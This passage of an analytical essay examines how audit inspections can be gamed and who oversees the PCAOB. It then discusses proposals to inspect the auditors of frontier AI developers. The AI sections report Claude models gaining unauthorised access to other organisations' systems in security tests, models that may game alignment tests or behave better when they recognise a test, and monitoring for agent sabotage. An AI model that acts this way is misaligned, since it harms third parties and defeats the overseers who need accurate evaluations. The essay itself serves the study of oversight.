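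In both countries the deception came to light because KPMG reported it. That is to the firm's credit, but it also means nobody knows how often auditors deceive inspectors without a colleague objecting, so KPMG may not be worse than its rivals.

### Making inspections harder to game

Random selection would make it pointless for firms to guess which audits will be inspected, and the American Accounting Association's summary suggests that regulators consider using it more. Whitehouse (2015) quotes James Doty, then the PCAOB's chairman, asking whether some random selection could also help show how widespread deficiencies are.

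Inspectors might find fewer bad audits if they selected them at random. At the PCAOB's 2024 deficiency rates, fifty inspections would have found about 18 deficient audits with risk-based selection and nine or ten with random selection. In 2023 the two rates were almost equal, so the change would have made almost no difference. NACD, an American association of company directors, defends risk-based selection as an appropriate use of limited resources, an argument that is stronger in a year like 2024. A missed fault also does more damage at a large company than at a small one.

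Random selection has a further weakness when inspections are rare. If inspectors had picked all 64 of their Deloitte audits at random in 2025, each of the firm's audits would have had about a one in 34 chance of selection, instead of one in 200 from the few random picks they made. A partner who wanted to neglect an unexciting client might accept either risk. Partners with risky clients would face a much lower chance of inspection than they do now. Bhaskar adds that random selection could make auditors more anxious, and their decisions worse, if they feel unable to manage the risk.

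Purely random selection would also remove any reward for a good record. An auditor may work harder this year partly to avoid closer scrutiny later. Liu and Matsuno (2026), in *PCAOB Monitoring and Auditor Effort*, propose to measure how much this matters. In their model, the chance that the PCAOB reports a deficiency is:

*chance of a reported deficiency = chance that inspectors detect and report a fault × chance that the work is faulty*

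Auditors control only the chance that their work is faulty, and inspectors look harder at those who had a deficiency in their last inspection. Researchers plan to estimate how auditors' effort would change if inspectors treated all auditors alike, but they have not yet reported results.

The best policy is probably to keep choosing most inspections by risk, but to choose a larger share at random than today. Inspectors could also choose some areas within each file at random. This would sacrifice less of the focus on risk than choosing whole audits at random, because inspectors could still open the riskiest files. It would also address the shift of hours towards receivables found in the experiment with 182 auditors.

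Locking files early prevents the kind of revision KPMG made in 2016. KPMG now locks its electronic files within two business days of issuing its report, and in 2024 the PCAOB adopted a standard that cuts the time allowed from 45 days to 14. A lock would not have helped in 2017, when the audits on the leaked list were still under way. It also doesn't stop someone from writing a new document and claiming it was left out by mistake. Inspectors can deal with that by treating any document from outside the locked file as new unless electronic records show when it was created. Under that rule, honest auditors would sometimes lose credit for work they had done but failed to file.

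Short notice mainly limits coaching. A partner who learns of an inspection a month ahead cannot rewrite a file that is already locked, but she can rehearse her answers. Some preparation is useful, since inspectors need to talk to people who remember the audit. Notice periods also matter little if the list of audits to be inspected leaks. Wada was assigned to inspect a different audit firm when he read out the names of KPMG's clients, so the PCAOB could have reduced the risk by letting fewer of its staff see each list.

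Starling Insights' *Modernizing US PCAOB Audit Inspections* (2026) describes the PCAOB's planned shift towards firms' quality control. This shift could make it easier for firms to predict which audits will be inspected. If inspectors used firms' own risk assessments, as the board's chairman has proposed, a firm would have a good idea of which files inspectors would open, because it knows how it has rated its clients. If inspectors also relied more on firms' internal inspections, they would be relying on reviews that partners can often prepare for.

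Regulators could measure how much advance knowledge matters by deliberately repeating what the PCAOB did after the KPMG leak. Each year they could choose some of the audits to inspect at the last moment, from the same risk group as the others, and compare the results. If the audits chosen late did much worse, firms had probably been preparing the ones they expected inspectors to choose.

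## Who oversees the inspectors

Congress created the PCAOB because peer reviewers had been too close to the firms they reviewed. But the PCAOB's inspectors can also be careless, short of time, hopeful of a job at a firm they inspect, or anxious to please whoever sets their budget, and investors cannot watch them work. In September 2026 a former PCAOB lawyer raised this concern about the board's latest inspection reports, which came out six months after the SEC replaced most of the board's members. The reports showed the Big Four's deficiency rate falling from 20% to 8% in a year, and he doubted that the auditors had improved so much.

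### The regress argument

The general form of this worry is a regress argument:

1. Investors rely on auditors whose work they cannot see. Auditors may be lax, so someone should check them.
2. Investors cannot see the inspectors' work either, and inspectors may be lax for similar reasons.
3. By the same reasoning, someone should check the inspectors.
4. Whoever checks the inspectors is another checker whose work investors cannot see.

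The chain of checkers either never ends or ends with someone nobody checks. If it ends, a sceptic can say that trust in everyone further down the chain depends on that last person's good behaviour.

The argument shows that no number of layers can make investors certain, but not that the layers are useless. Suppose 30% of audits would be deficient without inspection and 20% with diligent inspectors, and that lax inspectors achieve nothing. If inspectors are diligent in four years out of five, the average rate is 22%. An overseer who prevents half of the lax years lowers the average to 21%. A flawless overseer of that overseer could lower it by at most one more percentage point. Each new layer has less left to correct, so it is reasonable to stop after a few.

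That calculation assumes that the layers of oversight fail independently. If the pressure that makes inspectors lax also makes their overseer lax, the overseer will prevent few lax years, and a third layer drawn from the same group of people will not help much. An overseer is therefore useful mainly if it would stay strict when the inspectors did not.

Premise 4 is also weaker than it looks, because inspectors can have several overseers at once instead of a single chain of them, and some of those overseers can work in public. The PCAOB, for example, answers to the SEC, the courts and Congress, and it has to publish its results.

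### The SEC, the courts and Congress

The SEC has nearly complete control of the PCAOB. It appoints the board's five members after consulting the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve. It approves the board's budget and must approve its rules before they take effect. It can also raise, reduce or cancel the board's penalties and overturn a finding in an inspection report.

Since 2010 the SEC has been able to dismiss a PCAOB board member at any time and for any reason. Congress had allowed dismissal only for good cause, such as wilful abuse of authority. Beckstead and Watts, a small Nevada accounting firm that inspectors had criticised, and a campaign group challenged the arrangement. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the Supreme Court assumed that the President could likewise dismiss SEC commissioners only for cause. Five of the nine justices held that these two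 layers of protection left the President unable to hold the board to account. They struck out the board members' protection and left the rest of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in force.

The ruling made the board more accountable to elected politicians and more dependent on whoever runs the SEC. Both parties have used the power to remove board members. In June 2021, under a chairman appointed by President Biden, the SEC removed the PCAOB's chairman, William Duhnke, and invited candidates for all five seats.

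Appeals mostly protect audit firms from inspectors who are too strict. A firm can ask the SEC to review a finding it dislikes, but an investor who thinks inspectors missed something has no such right. The plaintiffs in the 2010 case likewise objected to too much oversight. Appeals don't address the main concern of the regress argument, which is that inspectors may be too lax, because when inspectors miss a problem there is no finding to appeal.

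Congress could deal with laxity because it can hold hearings and demand documents, and the party in control changes. But George Kramer, the former PCAOB lawyer who questioned the 2025 results in CLS Blue Sky Blog, says congressional oversight of the PCAOB has not been strong for many years.

Because the reports are published, anyone can compare them across firms and years, which is how Kramer noticed the fall. But the exchanges behind each report are confidential by law, so outsiders can see that something has changed but not why.

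### Inspectors who come from the firms

Inspectors have to understand audits, and most people who understand them have worked for an audit firm. Many inspectors later return to a firm, since firms value someone who knows what inspectors look for. An inspector who hopes for a job at a firm may go easy on it, or she may be especially strict to show that she can find faults the firm's own reviewers miss. The KPMG leak showed that people who move from an oversight board to a firm may also take confidential information with them.

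A board without former auditors would avoid these conflicts, but its inspectors would probably miss a lot. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act compromises by giving accountants two of the five seats. An accountant who chairs the board must have been out of practice for at least five years.

That rule does not stop several officials from having the same former employer. Kramer notes that PCAOB chairman Logothetis and his chief of staff used to work at EY. So did the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, who can decide firms' requests for review of inspection findings. EY improved the most among the Big Four in 2025. Kramer asks whether all three officials stayed out of decisions about EY's report. The PCAOB's ethics rules may have required its own two officials to do so, but he finds the rules unclear on this point.

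This makes the SEC a weaker check in EY's case, because it may have the same sympathies as the regulator it oversees. None of this is evidence that anyone did EY a favour, but each body could remove much of the doubt by publishing a list of who took part.

Ralf Bose ran APAS, Germany's audit regulator, while it was examining EY's audits of Wirecard. In December 2020 he told a parliamentary inquiry that he had bought Wirecard shares that April and sold them at a loss in May. The economics ministry, which is responsible for APAS, then removed him.

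Bose owned shares in a company whose auditor his own staff were examining, and news of serious faults in the audits could have lowered the share price. A regulator should forbid such trades because of that conflict of interest, whether or not he slowed the work down. Parliament did oversee the regulator in this case, but its members were asking their questions half a year after Wirecard had collapsed.

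### The PCAOB in 2025 and 2026

Project 2025, a set of conservative policy proposals for a second Trump administration, recommended abolishing the PCAOB. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have moved the board's work into the SEC. The Senate dropped that provision, which left the board in place.

Its chair, Erica Williams, left in July 2025, apparently at the request of the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, according to Ellis (2026) in *PCAOB finally publishes first audit inspection reports of Canadian accounting firms*. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) describes her as forced out. George Botic, a board member who had once run the inspections division, became acting chair. The next month the SEC advertised all five board seats, according to McGowan (2025) in *Audit Insider*.

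Logothetis and two other new members, Mark Calabria and Steven Laughton, took office on 10 February 2026. Laughton had been a senior member of the PCAOB's staff. Kyle Hauptman joined on 10 August. Botic is the only member left from the previous board.

In December 2025 the board's members unanimously approved a 9% budget cut, to $362.1 million, and cut their own pay by about half, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Votes to Halve Leaders' Pay, Cut Budget 9%* (2025). Ellis puts the staff reduction at about 5%. Inspectors had already visited fewer firms in 2025 (143) than in 2024 (171), although the three-year inspection cycle for small firms makes that number vary from year to year.

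Enforcement also fell in 2025. Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity* counts 37 completed disciplinary actions, down from 51 in 2024. Of the 2025 actions, 33 concerned the performance of audits, and the board completed 28 of those before Williams left and five afterwards. Penalties in the audit cases halved to $17.6 million, and less than 2% of that came after she left.

The board completed most of its audit cases in the first half of both years, with 30 in the first half of 2024 and ten in the second, then 24 and nine in 2025. Six of the seven cases that make up the yearly fall were therefore lost while Williams was still in charge, so the timing is less damning than it first looks. Her board was also unusually severe, imposing 76% of all the penalties in audit cases since the PCAOB began, and almost any successor would have looked mild. The collapse in penalties after July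 is harder to explain away, but five months is a short period and a few large cases can dominate a year's total.

The new leadership has talked openly about softer inspections. In December 2025 Hohl said that a fresh look at the programme could help "avoid unnecessary inspection findings", as quoted in King & Spalding's *Challenging PCAOB Inspection Findings* (2026). Logothetis argues for change on different grounds, warning in June 2026 that the board could become obsolete unless it evolved over the next three to five years, according to Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Must Evolve or Risk Becoming Obsolete, Chair Warns* (2026). His overhaul would shift inspections towards firms' quality control, and the outside council advising on it includes the chief auditor of Canada's regulator.

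Some evidence points away from laxity. In November 2026 the board created five specialised enforcement units, according to PCAOB's *All Academics Updates* (2026). Investors will be able to judge the units better once they have brought some cases.

The overhaul could make it harder for outsiders to monitor the board. If the board replaces Part I.A with the proposed severity scale and stops publishing results on the old basis, they will not be able to make the comparison that exposed the 2025 fall.

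### The case against the 2025 results

Kramer does not claim to know what happened. He argues that several oddities together make improvement alone an unlikely explanation.

The main point is the size of the fall in deficiency rates. Progress usually slows as a rate approaches zero, but the Big Four's rate fell by 12 percentage points in 2025, after falling by six the year before. KPMG had the highest rate of the four in 2025, at 13%, which was still lower than any of them had in 2024. EY's rate fell from 28% to 5%.

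He also points to the dates on the reports. In the previous round, all four were dated the same day in February 2025. In 2026, Deloitte's and KPMG's reports were dated 21 May, PwC's 12 June and EY's 22 July. The board was evidently ready to approve two of the reports in May, even if its new members needed time to learn the job. Kramer suspects that PwC and EY disputed findings in their drafts and that the board removed some. The PCAOB had issued a staff analysis with the previous year's results, but it published the latest reports in August 2026 without one.

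Kramer puts the chance that random variation explains EY's fall at 1 in 6,000, and the chance for the Big Four together at 1 in 14,000. Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, did the calculations, and Kramer checked them. He did not publish the workings but offers to send them to readers.

The figure for EY is easy to reproduce approximately. Inspectors found 18 of EY's 64 audits deficient in 2024 and 3 of 64 in 2025. The usual formula for comparing two proportions is:

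*z = (earlier rate − later rate) ÷ √[pooled rate × (1 − pooled rate) × (1/64 + 1/64)]*

The pooled rate is 21 out of 128, or 16.4%, which gives a z of 3.58. If nothing had changed, the chance of a fall that large would be about 1 in 5,800. An exact test, which suits small numbers better, gives about 1 in 3,600.

These odds assume, among other things, that the 64 audits are independent, but audits at one firm share software, templates and training. In 2024, 13 of EY's audits had insufficient testing of the client's controls. In 2025 only two did, according to PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young LLP* (2026). A single bad template could have caused many of the 2024 faults, and correcting it would have removed them together. If the 64 audits provide only as much information as 32 independent ones, the odds rise from 1 in 5,800 to about 1 in 175.

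Kramer also singled out EY after seeing that its result was the most striking. With six firms to choose from, the chance that at least one would show such a fall is up to six times as high as for a single firm chosen in advance, or about 1 in 1,000 based on his own figure. EY accounted for 15 of the Big Four's 30 fewer deficient audits. The deficiency rate at the other three fell from 17% to 9%, a drop that would happen by chance about once in 100 times.

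The calculation also assumes that EY's underlying rate would otherwise have stayed constant. It had been falling by nine points a year, from 46% in 2022 to 37% in 2023 and 28% in 2024. Had that continued, the rate for 2025 would have been 19%, and the chance of finding three or fewer deficient audits out of 64 would still have been only about 1 in 1,100.

Luck is therefore a poor explanation for EY's result under almost any reasonable assumptions. But the 1 in 6,000 is the chance of such a fall if nothing had changed, not the chance that EY improved. A real improvement would have produced equally long odds. Kramer accepts that the cause could be a change in audit practice, inspection methods or the regulator's attitude.

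### What EY knew in October 2025

The best evidence on the board's role predates the new members. In *Our commitment to audit quality* (October 2025), EY forecast a rate below 10% for its 64 inspected audits, based on written comments from the PCAOB's inspectors. A few days earlier, Botic had said that preliminary results for the six largest firms were better than in 2024, as Ho reported.

A deficiency rate below 10% means at most six of the 64 audits were deficient. EY's count fell by 15, from 18 in 2024 to three at the end of 2025. If the forecast was honest, at least 12 of that drop of 15 had already occurred four months before Logothetis took office, so the new board could have cleared at most three.

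The SEC is an even less likely source of the change. A firm can seek SEC review only after the board has issued the final report. EY's report is dated 22 July, and the PCAOB published it 22 days later, on 13 August. According to King & Spalding, the SEC has 30 days to decide whether to take a case and up to another 75 to rule on it, so it would have had to move unusually fast to finish in that time. The PCAOB also normally publishes a redacted version of a report during a review, and it did not do so here. The staggered dates may still mean that the board spent longer on EY's objections, but few findings were left to remove.

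Even so, inspectors who feared for their jobs might have let doubtful cases go without anyone telling them to. They did most of their work on the largest firms between April and August 2025, when the House voted to abolish the board and the SEC pushed out its chair.

If inspectors had become more lenient in general, rates should have fallen nearly everywhere. They fell at most groups of American firms, including small ones with no obvious political influence. Ho and Flook report that BDO's rate fell from 60% to 34%. But the rate rose slightly at foreign members of the six large networks. This suggests that inspectors did not become more lenient in general, but the comparison is not conclusive because the mix of foreign audits changes from year to year.

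### Other explanations

The published figures give little support to the explanation that is easiest to test, a change in how inspectors chose audits. At both EY and KPMG, the mix of risk-based, random and target-team selections was identical in 2024 and 2025. Inspectors also reviewed similar parts of the files. At EY, they reviewed revenue in 44 audits in 2024 and found nine deficient. In 2025, they reviewed it in 42 audits and found one deficient. PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026) shows a smaller fall in revenue deficiencies, from four in 45 audits to one in 43. Inspectors could still have chosen easier companies within the risk-based group, but the reports do not describe the companies well enough to tell.

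EY had fewer difficult clients for inspectors to review. Between January 2023 and June 2025 it lost a net 101 listed clients, partly on purpose to improve its audits, according to a Wall Street Journal article reposted in *EY's AuditClean Up* (professorelam, 2025). A firm can lower its deficiency rate by dropping its most difficult clients, even if its audits of the others don't improve. But Deloitte, KPMG and PwC all gained clients over the same period, and their deficiency rates also fell.

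EY's American audit staff also grew by 22% in two years, from 11,270 to 13,804 full-time equivalents, while its number of listed clients shrank. Some of that growth may not be new staff, because EY moved its information technology specialists into the audit practice. The firm also set up central teams for difficult subjects such as impairment, and it now does about 65% of its work on public companies before the client's year-end. These changes are sensible, and a central team could remove the same fault from many audits at once. But this is EY's own explanation of its success, and the firm has not shown which changes mattered.

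In EY's 2025 financial year, seven of the companies it audited restated their accounts to correct material errors, down from 15 the year before. This is only weak evidence of improvement, since restatements mostly concern older audits.

Firms may also have become better at contesting findings. A firm can object to a draft finding for any reason, and the board can change the draft as it sees fit. King & Spalding, a law firm that represents auditors in these disputes, says that challenges to Part I findings have increased in recent years. It bases this on a handful of reports on little-known firms, in which passages were blacked out pending SEC review. The PCAOB later reissued the one on a firm called Mancera, with wording that suggests the firm had won. A successful challenge is not necessarily a bad sign, since inspectors make mistakes and wrong findings should be removed.

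King & Spalding also advises firms to ask the SEC to order the removal of every trace of a rejected finding, so that clients will not ask about it. This would hide one of the few signs that a challenge had succeeded. The advice dates from 29 July 2026, a week after the date on EY's report, so it cannot have influenced the 2025 results, though it may influence the next ones.

The PCAOB released its staff report on the 2025 inspections on 22 October 2026. Kramer had hoped for a study that would explain the improvement, but according to Jha the report mainly records it. Rates were lower in several groups of firms and in several audit areas that had often caused trouble. Logothetis said that the board was still "working to identify the factors that produced these results". His answer is more candid than a confident explanation would have been, but the board still cannot say why its most prominent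 statistic fell by more than half.

On this evidence, EY's audits probably improved a good deal, partly because it dropped some clients. The new board can't have affected EY's figure much. It is still unclear whether inspectors were more lenient in 2025. For the other three firms, outsiders have no early forecast as specific as EY's to compare with the final count.

### Records that would settle it

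The explanations predict different things in the PCAOB's confidential files.

| Explanation | What the records would show |
|---|---|
| Audits improved | Few comment forms in 2025, and few faults when someone else reads the same files |
| Inspectors chose easier audits | Lower risk scores for the companies selected in 2025 than in 2024 |
| Inspectors became more lenient | Few comment forms in 2025, although the files contain faults that inspectors would have reported in 2024 |
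| The board or the SEC removed findings | More findings in the draft reports than in the final ones |

Comparing the drafts with the final reports would be quick, but a count of dropped findings would not show whether each was dropped for a good reason or as a favour. The firms' letters of objection and a record of how each board member voted would help to establish this.

Audit committees can already ask for some of this information. Kramer suggests that the committees of Big Four clients request the drafts, the comment forms and the firm's objections, which the firm is free to show them. New York Stock Exchange rules already require audit committees to review a yearly report from the auditor on material issues that official inquiries have raised. But a committee would have no duty to tell anyone else what it learned.

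The Sarbanes-Oxley Act keeps inspection records confidential unless someone presents them in a "public proceeding". Kramer thinks a congressional hearing would count, in which case Congress could make the records public, but no court has ruled on the question.

Even complete records would not show whether audits had improved or inspectors had become more lenient, because either would leave few comment forms. To find out, experienced inspectors from another regulator, perhaps Canada's, could re-examine a random sample of the Big Four audit files that the PCAOB inspected in 2024 and 2025. They would judge all the files by one standard, with the dates and original results removed. If they found the two years' audits about equally deficient, the American inspectors had probably become more lenient. If they found that the deficiency rate fell about as much as the published rate did, the firms'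 audits had improved. The files are confidential, so the study would need the cooperation of the PCAOB and the audit firms, or pressure from Congress.

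## Proposals to inspect the auditors of AI companies

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish their own assessments of how dangerous those models are. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, released a 186-page assessment in August 2026. Outside reviewers have begun to check such assessments, and from 2028 Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The public will see these auditors' conclusions but little of the work behind them, just as shareholders do with financial audits. Some researchers have therefore proposed a body like the PCAOB to inspect the auditors.

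### What an AI auditor examines

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors verify an AI company's claims about its safety and security, and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require access to information the company does not publish. The proposal covers "frontier" developers, whose models are at most about a year behind the best. Auditors would look at deliberate misuse (such as cyberattacks), unintended behaviour by the models, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI.

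Auditors would examine the whole company, because testing a model alone can miss a lot. For example, a developer may use its most powerful model only internally.

Suppose a company says that it monitors its AI agents for attempts at sabotage. A thorough auditor would find out what share of the agents' activity the monitor covers, plant some bad behaviour to see whether the monitor catches it, and check that somebody reads the alerts. A lazy auditor would only read the company's description of the monitor and judge it sensible. Both might publish the same conclusion that the monitoring is adequate. Readers could not easily tell which audit was thorough, because the details might be kept confidential to avoid helping attackers or competitors.

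Inadequate checks can go unnoticed for years. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of the US government's regular tests of facial recognition software. Until 2019 the testers did not compare error rates between demographic groups, so they missed that the software was up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. Companies can also use a good result to distract from other faults. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, advertised that its software was perfectly accurate when measured by a civil liberties group's method, while the company faced legal action over how it had collected images of people's faces.

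### The early proposal

Raji and colleagues were writing mainly about algorithms used in areas like hiring, policing and medicine. They thought lawmakers relied too much on audits that companies run or commission themselves, and argued that requiring audits would achieve little unless someone also designed the system surrounding the audits. Their proposals included an audit oversight board.

They compared audits in finance, environmental protection, health care and other fields to see what such a system needs. The systems differed in how audit targets were chosen, how independent auditors were, what access and legal protection they got, what qualifications and rules applied, and what had to happen after the audit. Nearly all had specific standards, and all gave auditors some way to see confidential information. Outsiders who studied AI products often had no such access, so an oversight board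 in 2022 would have had few proper audits to oversee.

### An auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues make the most detailed proposal. They want policymakers to create a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB.

| | PCAOB | Proposed AI body |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | The board writes them and the SEC approves them | The body writes them and government gives final approval |
| Inspection | Staff read selected audit files | Still to be designed; a second auditor might repeat the audit |
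| Penalties | Fines and bars | Fines, referrals to enforcement agencies and loss of accreditation |
| Funding | Fees on listed companies and brokers | "Diverse" sources |
| Board | Five members whom the SEC appoints, two of them accountants | Many members from outside AI and auditing; several governments could appoint and remove them |

The body would also track how many competent auditors exist and publish its analysis. As a private organisation, it could pay more than a government agency, which would help it compete with AI companies for the same experts.

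A second auditor who repeated the work could expose false evidence that an inspector reading the file would miss. Repeating the audit would also let inspectors estimate how much both auditors had missed, using a method that biologists use to count animals:

*estimated total faults = first auditor's faults × second auditor's faults ÷ faults that both found*

If the first auditor finds 20 faults, the second finds 15, and 12 are on both lists, the estimated total is 25. Together they found 23, so about two remain undetected. The estimate is too low if both auditors tend to overlook the same faults, which is likely when they trained in the same small field.

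Funding is the weakest part of the proposal. The PCAOB's fees are compulsory and thousands of companies pay them, so no single payer has much influence. Only a handful of companies develop frontier models. If five of them voluntarily paid equal shares, each would have a good deal of power, since it could withhold 20% of the budget. A levy set by law would be safer because the companies would have to pay it.

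Giving several governments a say would make it harder for one administration to replace the whole board, as the SEC nearly did with the PCAOB in 2026. But the governments would have to agree on standards or let them vary by country, and Congress seems very unlikely to let foreign governments help discipline the auditors of American companies.

Such a body would take years to set up. In the meantime, Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for public reports on the quality of audits, at least every quarter. These would cover whether an audit report gives enough detail for someone else to repeat the work, whether it discloses the limits on the auditor's access, and whether auditors given the same evidence reach the same conclusion. Customers and insurers could then put pressure on companies that use weak auditors, though the researchers accept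 that the effect of this pressure would be limited.

Having AI companies pay for this stopgap would repeat the mistake made with the Public Oversight Board, which relied on funding from the firms it oversaw. Philanthropists and insurers would be better funders.

Several contributors to the proposal work at METR and Apollo Research, which assess AI models. The new body would presumably inspect both organizations. These contributors know the work well, but their employers, as established auditors, may benefit from accreditation rules that keep newcomers out.

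### Audits without inspectors in Illinois

Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026, requiring large frontier developers to undergo independent audits. California and New York also regulate frontier developers, but neither requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois audit requirement begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first counts as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

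The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act and assesses its internal controls for compliance. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that auditors need demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in AI safety. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains that the developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the fee cannot depend on the result and the two can have no other financial connection. A summary and a redacted report must be published within 30 days, according to Carahsoft, a technology vendor, and the state's attorney general and emergency management agency also receive the results.

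The Act sets rules for choosing an auditor, but it does not appear to make anyone responsible for inspecting the auditor's work. State officials may notice when a report lacks detail, but they are less likely to notice that an auditor did the tests badly if the report is well written.

Auditors will also have a lot of freedom. The Act requires them to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which in accounting means a detailed set of rules, but AI has no equivalent. Much of what they check will be the developer's own safety framework, which the Act requires the company to write, publish and follow. The framework has to cover certain subjects, such as cybersecurity and the risks of using models internally, but a company that promises less on each will find it easier to comply. According to Latham & Watkins, the auditor concludes only whether the developer has "substantially complied".

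### Supervised certifiers in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act (2024) requires public authorities to supervise "notified bodies", the independent organisations that certify some high-risk AI systems. Each member state names an authority that assesses these bodies before they start work, monitors them afterwards, and can restrict, suspend or withdraw their right to certify. If the European Commission doubts a body's competence, it can investigate, and it can step in if the member state does not act.

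But for most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as software for screening job applicants, the provider checks its own compliance without a notified body. The main exceptions are some biometric systems and products such as medical devices, which often needed outside certification already. The Commission enforces separate rules for general-purpose models like Claude. It can evaluate such a model or appoint independent experts to do so, but the developer does not need a certificate from a notified body.

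The European system is still a useful precedent because it controls who may certify and lets authorities remove a bad certifier. Illinois could copy both features without creating a new board. It is less clear how often the European authorities will examine individual certifications, and the PCAOB's experience with BF Borgers suggests that a regulator with the power to remove an auditor can be slow to use it.

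### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines the company's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates this risk as low and makes its case through eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities.

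The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". They had less evidence than a PCAOB inspector has. In an earlier review in March, METR (2026) used other material as well as an unredacted report.

The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that their own methods would have revealed a higher risk. Their conclusion is much weaker than a clean audit opinion, and it will stop holding as the models improve. The internal version of the report included examples missing from the public one, which led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring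 was weaker than outsiders would have believed.

Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues say their conclusions did not change after the company saw the draft. METR disclosed this voluntarily. An oversight body could require every auditor to disclose the same information.

An earlier METR review is a closer match for a Part I.A deficiency. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR criticised the staff survey Anthropic used as part of its evidence, which had a small sample and crude answer options. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of evidence from elsewhere, including its own tests of the model, but would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in Anthropic's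 report alone. Anthropic had reached the right answer without enough support, much as Deloitte may have done with Issuer B.

METR then got much better access. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff company computers, desks, and nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team has, and it gave up any veto over publishing their risk analysis (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). The company kept the right to redact confidential information.

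According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic used its right to redact to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

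Readers cannot check that judgement because they cannot see the redacted evidence, much of which METR and Anthropic both thought had several plausible interpretations. An inspector with a legal right to see the evidence could check the judgement. This is probably the best argument for a PCAOB-style body, since the auditors with the most access may be able to publish the smallest share of what they find.

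Some critics doubt that METR is independent enough to do this work. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges notes that accountants would have to withdraw from an audit over some relationships that are common in this field, such as having lived with or dated someone at the client. Anthropic can also end METR's access at any time.

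Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets its own conditions, including that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. That rule does not cover friendships between evaluators and company staff. METR criticised Anthropic's evidence in May and October, which is some reassurance, but it agreed with the company's overall rating both times, and outsiders cannot tell whether less friendly reviewers would have agreed too.

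### Standards to inspect against

A PCAOB inspector can cite a standard that the auditor broke. Without a standard, a finding would just be a second opinion, a complaint accountants already make about PCAOB findings. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that frontier AI audits have no universally accepted criteria detailed enough to use.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues that it is too early to talk about auditing. Companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify, in Cotra's view, and nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. A model may score well on an alignment test because it learned in training to game the test. Cotra wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Other scientists could then judge the investigators, and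 companies would find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones.

This would work well for evidence that companies are willing to publish, but they can withhold a lot, as Anthropic's redactions showed six weeks after Cotra's essay.

Some inspection could begin before the science is settled. An inspector can see that someone has counted a missing survey answer as a "no", or that an auditor tested a different version of a model from the one in use, without a theory of misalignment. Enforcing rules about such basic matters would catch careless auditors, but it would not show whether a careful auditor's methods can detect a dangerous model. A clean inspection could therefore give people more confidence in those methods than they deserve.

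### A record to inspect

AI companies keep very detailed records of what their models do, and reviewers can search these records again. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how staff gathering transcripts to share with METR in August found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

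The fourth incident was discovered because Anthropic was preparing to show its records to an outsider. A second reviewer could also repeat the whole search, so AI records are better suited to a backcheck than a stock count from last December is. But the company assembles the records, so a reviewer has to check that none are missing.

Complete and honest audit records can still be misleading, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in normal use. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its assessment. A second auditor who ran the same test would get the same reassuring result. A financial auditor who suspects that a bank letter is forged can write to the bank, but someone checking an AI audit may have no comparable independent source.

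Accountants must keep an audit file, but no general rule requires an AI evaluator to keep one. According to Cotra, METR's report on a security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, gives the investigators' methods but not their prompts or code. An oversight body could require auditors to keep such material for inspectors, even if it is never published.

### Few audits to compare

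The PCAOB inspects hundreds of audits a year, but a board that inspects AI auditors might have fewer than ten audits to inspect. METR has assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI (METR 2026, June progress report), and Anthropic also uses SecureBio and Accenture.

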